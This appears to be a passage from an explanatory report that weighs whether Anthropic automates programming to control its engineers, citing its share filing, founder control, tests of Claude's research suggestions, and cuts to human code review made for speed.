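None of these sources shows that Anthropic or OpenAI automates programming to gain power over its engineers. Anthropic's stated reason is speed, and it says it does not reward people for how many lines of code they write. Competition comes up repeatedly in the sources. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share filing to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps to build AI. He also notes that a special class of share lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. This gives them control over investors and trustees, but not over how anyone programs.

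The order in which companies automate work is better evidence of a control motive than their silence about it, since they would hardly announce such a motive in documents written for investors and the public. Senior researchers are presumably the hardest to replace, because they decide which experiments are worth running. A company that mainly wanted to weaken its staff's bargaining position would want to automate those decisions early, even if the results were somewhat worse. Anthropic handed over coding first, where Claude performs best. It has tested Claude's research judgement by asking for the next step at moments when a researcher had gone wrong, and one model's suggestion was better 64% of the time. Where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. People still make most of these decisions, as we would expect if performance determines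 what the company automates.

Lopopolo's team cut back human review to move faster. Anthropic may face the same pressure, because it expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but no system yet exists to verify this.
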